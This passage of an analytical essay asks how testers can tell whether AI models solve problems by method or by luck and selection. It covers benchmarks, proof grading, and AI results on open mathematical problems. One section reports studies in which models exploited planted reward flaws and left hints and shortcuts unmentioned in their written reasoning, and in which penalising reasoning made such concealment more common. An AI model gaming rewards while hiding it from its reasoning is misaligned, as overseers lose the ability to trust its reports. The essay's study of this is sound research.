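The 39.8% is also a poor guide to the newest models, the leading ones of which now score above 90% on the similar puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Either recent models are much better than the 14, or the automatically written problems are harder for reasons that have little to do with inferring rules.

The benchmark also sorts correct answers by the rule the solver gives. If [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8], a solver may give one rule that doubles every element, or separate rules for the first and second elements. Both answers turn [5, 6] into [10, 12], but only the first covers every element in a list of three. The tester could check more directly whether the solver can handle a list of three by giving it one.

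### Defining a concept and using it

Asking a model to apply a concept it has just defined is a larger change to the problem. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly.

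| Task | Example | Published failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether a poem is a haiku | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write a haiku about friendship | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill a gap so that a poem becomes a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing between yes and no scores 1. The published rate of 55% therefore means that the models were wrong on about 28% of these questions.

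In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". The researchers then asked whether the two words rhyme, and it answered no. They call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

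Their explanation starts with why short exams work for people. Nobody can check a student's understanding of haikus on every possible poem, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake every time, so a few well-chosen questions can expose every common error.

An interpretation is a function f that labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. H is the set of interpretations that people hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that any f in H that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has therefore understood the concept. The same conclusion holds for a language model only if its possible misunderstandings are also in H. A model with an interpretation outside H can answer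 the keystone questions correctly and fail elsewhere, so exam questions written for people would be poor evidence of whether it understands the concept.

One objection is that people show the same gap, since many students can recite a definition and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this, and say that a teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before being convinced. In their terms, if people who define a concept correctly often misuse it, then a definition is not a keystone, and a model that does the same has not failed in a way that people don't. Human errors undermine an exam's validity only if people can make them while still answering every exam question correctly, in which case the exam was already a bad test of people.

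Whether the 32 definitions are keystones depends on how people understand the concepts, but the researchers tested no people. They answer the concern that the tasks may be too hard with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. This answer is persuasive for the rhyme, but less so for a game theory task that asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Someone who understands that definition could easily get the table wrong on the first try. Two of the models failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of those in psychology.

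Some of the answer keys are also open to dispute. For psychology, the models had to decide whether internet forum posts showed a particular bias, and the key was the majority view of three psychologists. The models were wrong on 31% to 41% of these questions, but some of the psychologists must have disagreed with the key too. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on only 9% of the classification questions in game theory, where the answers follow from the definitions.

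The researchers also tried a stricter keystone that required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, and they report only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions without a mistake. A solver that gets each question right 90% of the time would do that 35% of the time.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked a model to produce either an example of a concept or something that was not an example, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini about 1.5%. A model that rejects its own example has made a mistake at one step or the other, so the experiment needs no comparison with people. The large difference between the two models suggests that the problem depends on the model. All of these models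 are now old, and their rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Grading whole proofs

A tester can read the solution instead of changing the problem. The CoT-Pass@K measure uses a language model as the reader, and First Proof uses expert referees. An early experiment with human graders showed how much a score based on final answers can miss.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shortly after the competition, so the problems could not have been in the training data. Each problem asks for a full proof, worth up to seven points. Each model attempted every problem four times, and experienced competitors graded the proofs.

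The first six models all scored below 5%, and none of their nearly 150 proofs earned full marks. Yet OpenAI had reported that one of them, o3-mini, scored 87% on the AIME, the answer-only competition that comes before the Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers added when it came out, scored about 25%. The models skipped essential steps, relied on unproved assumptions, and claimed that patterns always held after checking a few small cases. They nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. When the researchers had language models grade the proofs, the scores were up to 20 times too high.

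Despite the low marks, luck cannot explain a score of 87% on the AIME, where a guess is right once in a thousand times. More likely, the models had methods for finding answers that did not extend to proving them. Spotting a pattern in small cases often gives the right number, and training that rewards only the final number does not discourage this. Whether such a model understands AIME problems depends on whether "a problem of that kind" includes explaining why the answer is right.

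Models have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest. In July 2025, four months later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the competition's own graders marked its proofs. That system explored many solutions in parallel before answering, so it did some selection internally, but without an answer key. By October 2026, First Proof's referees were passing nine of ten research-level solutions from ProofCouncil. The gap between answers and proofs has narrowed greatly, but a tester still has to read a given model's proofs to know whether it has closed that gap.

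### What written reasoning leaves out

A proof's validity does not depend on how the writer found it, so reading a solution can show whether it is correct without showing whether the written steps led the model to its answer. A model might recall an answer from its training data and then write a sensible derivation of it.

One way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to alter that reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. The answer changed often on some tasks but rarely on others, where the model could not have depended much on what it had written.

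Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a different test, in which researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer and picked out the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning argued for the answer without showing that it came from the hint. Anthropic also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

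Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts are ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program only to pass the tests. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

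Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

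The run was small and did not contribute to Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for a product. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But testers outside a company usually can't check how the company trained a model, so they don't know how far to trust reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

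Some of a model's reasoning may never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. Models of this kind pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next word. The more reasoning they do in these passes, the less a reader can learn about it from the text.

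Altered problems do not have this weakness. A model that multiplies 4 by 6 when it should use 12 will answer 375 whether or not it explains how, and a memorised answer will be wrong on a variant whose correct answer is different. Written reasoning is most useful for choosing which variant to try next. If a solution seems to rest on an unstated assumption, the tester can write a problem in which that assumption is false.

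### Looking for luck inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal state can try to use that instead of the model's text. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, looked for internal signals that separate genuine solutions from lucky ones. They ran three small models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, three times each on 200 GSM8K problems.

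The researchers measured how strongly a model's internal state at each token it wrote was statistically related to the correct answer. They counted tokens with unusually high values as peaks. They called a problem "genuine" if the model solved it in all three runs and at least one peak token was the same each time, and "lucky" if the model solved it but the runs had no peak token in common. They then tested whether the number of peaks differed between the two groups.

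| Model | Solved in all three runs | "Genuine" | "Lucky" | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 159 | 58 | 101 | −0.83 |
| Qwen-14B | 188 | 68 | 120 | −0.93 |
| Llama-8B | 116 | 68 | 48 | −0.66 |

An effect size of 0 means the groups don't differ, and 1 or −1 means they don't overlap. At −0.93, if one problem is picked at random from each group, the difference is in the same direction about 96% of the time. Yauw and colleagues take these very large effects as evidence that the number of peaks can be used to distinguish reasoning from lucky guesses.

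However, much of the effect comes from how the groups were defined. A run without peaks cannot share one with another run, so problems without peaks automatically count as lucky, and the number of peaks was bound to differ between the groups. For Qwen-14B, 99 of the 120 lucky problems had no peaks, while every genuine problem had at least one. When the researchers required more overlap between runs before calling a problem genuine, the average effect shrank from 0.81 to 0.51.

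The label "lucky" is also hard to defend. In each row of the table, the genuine and lucky problems add up to the number solved in all three runs, so the model solved every lucky problem three times out of three. Guessing a numerical answer correctly three times in a row is very unlikely, so most of these successes were probably not luck in the ordinary sense. The researchers checked whether shared peaks were more common on problems that a model solved every time and found no statistically significant difference for any of the three models.

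Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. According to the main text, genuine problems have fewer peaks than lucky ones, but the appendix's count of lucky problems without peaks implies the opposite, at least for Qwen-14B. Many of the shared peaks also fell on the opening word of the reasoning, such as "Okay". Qwen-14B began every solution with "Okay", so the word can hardly show that the model has solved a particular problem.

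The method also requires the correct answer, because it measures how closely the internal state relates to that answer. Nobody could use it to judge an answer to an unsolved problem. A more convincing study would label solutions as lucky by independent means, such as failure on altered versions of the same problem, and then look for an internal signal that predicts the label on new problems.

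## Successes and failures on open mathematical problems

Open problems are attractive as tests because a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found. They have no answer key, but a proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof without one. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. But a proof cannot show how often the system that produced it succeeds, because it contains no record of failed attempts or of other problems the system failed to solve.

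The mathematician Terence Tao raised this objection in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, he found four faults with the evidence:

- **Failures.** "Successes are announced and failures are not," so outsiders don't know the success rate.
- **Costs.** Companies often leave out the number of attempts and the computing they used.
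- **Human help.** They have not published the prompts, so a skilled mathematician may have steered the model towards the answer.
- **Contamination.** It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and so in the training data.

Tao treats contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a published solution. Further along, it combines known techniques in a new way, which is also how mathematicians solve many problems. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth fault: companies test different models on different problems, so nobody can compare the models.

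### Ten results from an unknown number

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on 1 August 2026, has most of these faults. It presents "a selection of ten results" in fields from sphere packing to quantum complexity. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments. People then used the same model to turn them into papers, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI estimated the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000, based on the prices of its cheaper Sol model, but did not say how many problems it had tried.

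Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out the omission the same day. He gives the cost as $2,000 for each problem, but OpenAI's figure is for all ten together. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* similarly complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the time, people and energy that went into the unsuccessful attempts.

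Ten successes would be a success rate of 50% if the model tried 20 problems, or 1% if it tried 1,000. A user of a social network for mathematicians passed on a rumour from an unnamed source ("word on the math streets of SF") that the model tried about 500, which would make the rate 2% (theHigherGeometer, 2026). That figure is too poorly sourced to establish the rate.

The unreported number of attempted problems also affects the cost per solution. At $2,000 for ten solutions, each one cost $200. If the model had tried 500 problems and spent $200 on each, the ten solutions would have cost $100,000 in total, or $10,000 each. Failed attempts may well cost more than successful ones, because a model that finds a proof can stop.

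In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. This time the company indicated roughly how many problems it had tried. It said it had set an internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and "a few other high-impact problems" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). The agents took about 88 hours to find the solution.

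This case also illustrates Tao's other concerns. OpenAI said that rumours of two solved Millennium problems had inspired its effort. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. None of this shows that the model saw their work. But knowing that somebody has just solved a problem helps a company choose one that is within reach, and a success rate does not reflect that help.

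### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI disclosed much more on 6 October, when it published 722 papers by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so there were about 9 results for every 100 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

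The 9% includes partial solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the 4,000 problems. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which changes the rate very little.

A single prompt leaves a mathematician little room to steer the model, which partly addresses Tao's concern about human help. It does not by itself rule out selection among attempts, because a company can run the same prompt several times. Some results also did not come from the standard procedure. According to OpenAI, these include one of the most striking, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved.

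OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, the computing used in roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. That average excludes the failures. If each of the 4,000 problems had taken three hours, the whole effort would have used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results and 51 for each full solution. At the same prices, each result would have cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

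Leech and colleagues contrast the 372 out of 4,000 with a much higher success rate, 45%, which they attribute to an earlier announcement by OpenAI, citing a post on X by Elliot Glazer. They do not say which problems the 45% covers. It cannot be a rate for the ten August results, because OpenAI's announcement of those gave no number of attempts. Even if the 45% is accurate, it need not conflict with the 9%, because a model can solve nearly half of one list of problems and a tenth of another. Without knowing the problems behind the 45%, nobody can tell whether the model got worse, the problems got harder or the definition of success changed.

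### What mathematicians asked for

A week before the October release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study published recommendations for AI companies. The group, which OpenAI had helped to assemble, describes them in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). After OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details, the group had asked mathematicians for their views, and more than 600 replied.

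In the recommendation most relevant to selection, the group asked companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many others of comparable difficulty their models had tried and failed to solve. The table compares this and other requests with what OpenAI did in October.

| Request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems tried |
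| How the company chose the problems | Not explained in the announcement |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Provided for ten results |
| Time and cost for each result | Estimates of computing, averaging three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Lean proofs as far as possible | Complete for 42% by 10 October |
| Publication in a repository that no AI company controls | Published in OpenAI's own GitHub repository |
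| No more testing of advanced problems on private models | Declined |

OpenAI said it was exploring community-run alternatives to its repository. It refused the last request, saying it needs to test its internal models on mathematics and science to develop better tools for those fields.

The total of 4,000 is the most useful item in the release for judging how often the model succeeds, and OpenAI had given no comparable figure in August. But the group had asked about problems of comparable difficulty. A 9% success rate is impressive if the 3,628 failures include many famous problems that nobody expected a model to solve, but less so if most are minor questions that few people have tried. Readers would need a list of the failures to tell which is the case.

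The successes alone are slight evidence that the list was not simply padded with easy problems. Leech and colleagues report that the successes include apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important. That is 18%, twice the overall rate, and the success rate on attempted problems would be higher still if the model had not tried all 500. But importance is not the same as difficulty, and an AI's ranking is a rough guide to either.

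### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Choosing the problems before testing removes most of these doubts. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester did this in FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. Bloom runs a website that catalogues them, which listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them still open, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

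Bloom had criticised the use of this catalogue as a measure of AI progress, because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. For the benchmark, he picked the open problems he considered hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a person had produced it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. His list has 68 conjectures from 65 problems. One problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so this problem became three conjectures.

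Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could use standard software and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access or human help. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved problem 74, which is about networks, for $218, and proved problem 126, about prime factors, for $247. Four other models solved none: OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its update, Fable 5.1.

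OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the testers calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. The attempts that used up the budget had therefore cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less, which excluded a third solution, a $405 disproof of problem 1. The correction keeps the comparison with the other models fair but may slightly disadvantage GPT-6 Astra, because its display still showed about $140 left when it had spent $300, and it may have paced its work accordingly.

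Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this conjecture.

### What the scores can rule out

A model with an average success rate p on problems of this kind fails all 68 with probability (1 − p)^68. This equals 5% when p is 4.3%, so at the 95% confidence level each of the four zeros rules out only success rates above about 4%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% is below that limit, and the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0.4% to 10%.

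The benchmark run alone is therefore modest evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than the others. If each of the two solutions was equally likely to come from any of the five models, both would come from GPT-6 Astra one time in 25. Further attempts provide stronger evidence. The testers reran GPT-6 Astra on the same problems, with larger budgets and various settings, and it solved five of the 68 at least once. The table includes the original run.

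| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time. If each of the other four models had even a 50% chance of solving each one, the probability that all eight of their attempts would fail is only 0.4%. On these problems, at least, the difference between GPT-6 Astra and the other models as a group is very unlikely to be due to chance.

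The 3% score estimates how often one attempt on a fixed budget succeeds. The count of five solved problems measures coverage, meaning how many problems were solved at least once, and the number of attempts varies from problem to problem. A company could truthfully announce "five famous problems solved" from the same experiment, but Epoch AI stresses that this count is not a benchmark score.

A low score in this test also underestimates mathematical ability, because the model has to translate its argument into Lean. In May, an OpenAI model found a disproof for another Erdős problem, on unit distances, that took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could find such an argument and still run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

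Bloom's list also leaves out the problems that AI had already solved. He chose from those still open in August 2026, after many people had spent months trying AI on the catalogue, and he estimated that AI had already solved three to five others of the same calibre. Including those would raise the share solved to between 7% and 10%. That range combines GPT-6 Astra's two solutions with results from other systems and unknown budgets, so it isn't a score for any model, but it shows how much the starting date matters.

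By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's October release. This 25% again counts any success by anyone, regardless of how much was spent, but it is more informative than most announcements because Bloom fixed the list before he could know which problems would be solved.

### What the failures cost

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, given a budget of $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. At that budget, the 66 failures cost $300 each and the two successes cost $465 together, for a total of $20,265, or about $10,100 per solution. With its actual, larger budget, GPT-6 Astra solved three problems for about $37,000, or roughly $12,000 each.

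Further solutions were more expensive. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Most of the extra money went on problems that stayed unsolved. The testers completed 172 attempts at 56 of these, between two and five for each, and none succeeded. The disproof of problem 74 cost $218 by comparison, but that sum covers only the attempt that worked, and nobody knew in advance that the problem was solvable.

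Google DeepMind had described the same difficulty in May. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran the AlphaProof Nexus system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and staff had by then written in Lean. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this does not include the full cost of discovery, because finding the nine meant searching all 353. If each search had cost only $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The real figure was probably higher, since an unsuccessful search continued for up to 3,000 rounds.

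The count of nine solved statements depends on what counts as a separate problem, because some of the 353 statements are parts or variants of the same one. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine belong to seven problems, of which only four were clearly settled. Lean also cannot detect a badly translated question. In two cases, the original wording did not specify which of several definitions of density applied, and the system first proved an unintended statement. It also solved the corrected versions.

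In the elaborate system that searched the 353 statements, agents shared a pool of partial proofs, other models ranked these, and a specialised program called AlphaProof filled in gaps. The researchers then tried a much simpler version, in which each agent worked alone, writing a proof and revising it using Lean's error messages. With up to 100 attempts per problem, the simple version also solved all nine. It was cheaper on most of them, but on two of the hardest, the elaborate system cost between a fifth and a half as much.

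This result is impressive but limited by selection, because the researchers ran the simple version only on the nine problems that the elaborate one had already solved. They therefore could not find out what share of the 353 problems it would solve. Even if it solved all nine, its overall success rate could be lower if it needed many more attempts, or it might have solved some problems that the elaborate system could not.

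In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran a fuller comparison on another set of problems from the same study, 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). AlphaProof Nexus had proved 44 of them (9%). Adamczewski gave general-purpose models a few simple tools and $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. On a random subset of 100, with $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 solved 44%.

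The problems were the same, so the rise from 9% to 30% did not come from choosing easier ones. The rise does not prove that simple agents are better, since two of the three models came out two or three months after the one AlphaProof Nexus used. But neither a more complex agent nor access to the mathematical literature improved the scores, which suggests that the elaborate design added little. Nobody has reviewed all 492 translations into Lean, so some of the solved conjectures may be easier than their authors intended.

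The costs in this study show why failures need to be included. Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it solved. If it used its full $50 on each of the 345 it failed to solve, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution. Only the $127 figure is a guide to the cost of getting one of these conjectures solved without knowing in advance which ones the model can solve.

### Why a low success rate need not mean luck

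Blind guessing would almost certainly not produce a single valid research-level proof in 4,000 attempts, and OpenAI's model had 372 full or partial results. A success rate of 3% or 9% therefore doesn't suggest that the model was guessing at random, though that would be a reasonable reading if the answers were short numbers.

A success rate depends as much on the problems as on the model. The table lists the rates with a known denominator.

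| Problems | System | Tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's Erdős list | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Bloom's Erdős list | GPT-5.5 | 68 | 0 | 0% |
| Erdős statements in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| OEIS conjectures | GPT-5.5 | 492 | about 128 | 26% |
| OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | 147 | 30% |
| OpenAI's October list | Unreleased model | about 4,000 | 372, some partly | 9% |

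GPT-5.5 solved a quarter of the OEIS conjectures with $50 for each but none of Bloom's problems with $300 for each. Most of the OEIS conjectures have had little attention, and for 47% of them the OEIS entry on the sequence cites no literature. Most of Bloom's problems have resisted specialists for decades. The difference in results is therefore not evidence that the model understands mathematics on one list and guesses on the other. Mathematicians also fail at nearly all the famous problems they attempt, and people don't attribute their occasional successes to luck.

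A tester has to look at repeated attempts on each problem to separate luck from method. Across all its runs on Bloom's list, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of roughly 200 completed attempts, or 7%. If every attempt on every problem had a 7% chance of success, the 14 successes would have been spread over about 13 problems. They fell on only five, with ten on problems 74 and 126.

The testers may have repeated problems 74 and 126 because they had already been solved, so one success on each should be set aside. That leaves eight successes in eight attempts, which would have a chance of less than one in a billion if the success rate were 7%. So despite its low average, the model solves a few of these problems almost every time and most of them rarely or never. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom also found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four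 proofs of problem 126, so the model was not just repeating itself.

By contrast, GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, which is consistent with any success rate between about 1% and 90%. Choosing the successful attempt mattered here, since a tester who stopped after one run of each problem would probably have recorded two more failures. The model may have needed some luck to find the right idea early enough to finish within its budget, but it still had to turn that idea into a complete proof.

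None of this shows that GPT-6 Astra has a general method for hard Erdős problems. Understanding, in the working sense, requires success across a kind of problem, and repeated success on problem 74 covers only one. Knowing what the solved problems have in common and how they differ from the unsolved ones would help, which is another reason for companies to publish their failures.

Tsoukalas and colleagues read AlphaProof Nexus's best partial proofs for a random sample of the problems it had failed to solve. Often the system had left one step unproved, and that step restated the original problem in slightly different words. Instructions not to do this had no effect. In other cases it relied on nonexistent theorems that it described as well known. Lean rejected all of these proofs, but a reader who saw only the nine successes would not have known that the system made such mistakes.

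## Whether search with selection can itself be understanding

AlphaProof Nexus wrote many proofs and kept the ones that passed Lean's checks, much as mathematicians discard ideas that fail. A method and selection over many trials are rival explanations of a reported success, but a single system can use both. Philosophers and psychologists debated how far the two overlap long before language models existed.

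### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. The view comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block's argument has five steps:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
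2. A very large team could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could use the list. After each remark, it would find the conversations that begin the same way, pick one at random and type the next sentence.
4. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, so the view under attack counts it as intelligent.
5. The machine is not intelligent, because it only retrieves replies that its programmers thought of.

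Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. The fifth step of his argument is the one a critic would resist, and he supports it with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His play looks brilliant until people learn how he does it. Block does not require intelligent systems to work as people do, and he allows that Martians with very different minds could be intelligent. He excludes the table because its processing is so simple, and says that an identical table produced by a cosmic accident would be no more intelligent.

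The table is an extreme case of selection. If the team wrote down every possible conversation and crossed out the nonsense, everything sensible in the replies would come from the team's judgment. Yet the table would pass a held-out test, solve any number of altered problems and succeed on a hundred runs in a row. If looking up an answer counts as a method, the table also satisfies the working definition of understanding.

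An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that there are roughly 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable counterexample refutes such a claim. He adds, less persuasively, that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible and so could store a table of any size.

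The reply works against a definition, but a tester wants to know whether an actual machine is a table, and size matters for that question. There are more than 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each can store at most 1.6 × 10^13 bits, far less than one bit per pair. If it correctly multiplies nearly every pair a tester picks at random, it must be calculating. This doesn't rule out a mixture of stored answers and shortcuts, which Block also considered and which is closer to what testers of language models worry about.

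### Campbell's blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all real gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention, that is, trying things without knowing whether they will work and keeping what does. Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes him as saying that going beyond existing knowledge necessarily involves "fumbling in the dark". Someone who already knew which idea would work would learn nothing new by finding it. If Campbell is right, a long record of failures is a normal part of discovery and can't by itself count against understanding.

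The main objection is that human guesses are not blind. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, point out that an astronomer's new conjecture is usually about astronomy. A chemist who wants to explain how a compound behaves starts with similar compounds. Stein and Lipton reply that the rules of thumb behind these guesses mostly survived earlier trial and error. They compare these rules to a half-wing, which may have helped an animal trap insects before it made flight possible.

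They also suggest that thinkers forget many of their failed ideas or never become conscious of them, and illustrate this with a swindle described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A con man tells half the gamblers on a mailing list that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. He then drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. If he starts with 1,024 gamblers, one of them will receive ten correct predictions in a row. That gambler is like someone who hears only about a model's successes.

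Stein and Lipton's reply concedes most of the objection. A rule of thumb that began as a lucky accident still guides today's guess, just as Thorndike's Cat 12 no longer fumbled by its last trials. Campbell's thesis is then about where knowledge originally comes from, and even there it has exceptions. *Without Miracles* gives the example of neural networks trained by backpropagation, which calculates how to change the weights instead of trying random changes. Developers train language models this way.

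Dean Keith Simonton became the theory's most active defender among psychologists. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he had made it an easier target by calling it Darwinian and by treating "blind" as "random", which Campbell never did. He now defines blindness as not knowing in advance how useful an idea will be. He gives each idea three values from 0 to 1 and combines them as follows:

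creativity = (1 − initial probability) × usefulness × (1 − prior knowledge)

sightedness = initial probability × usefulness × prior knowledge

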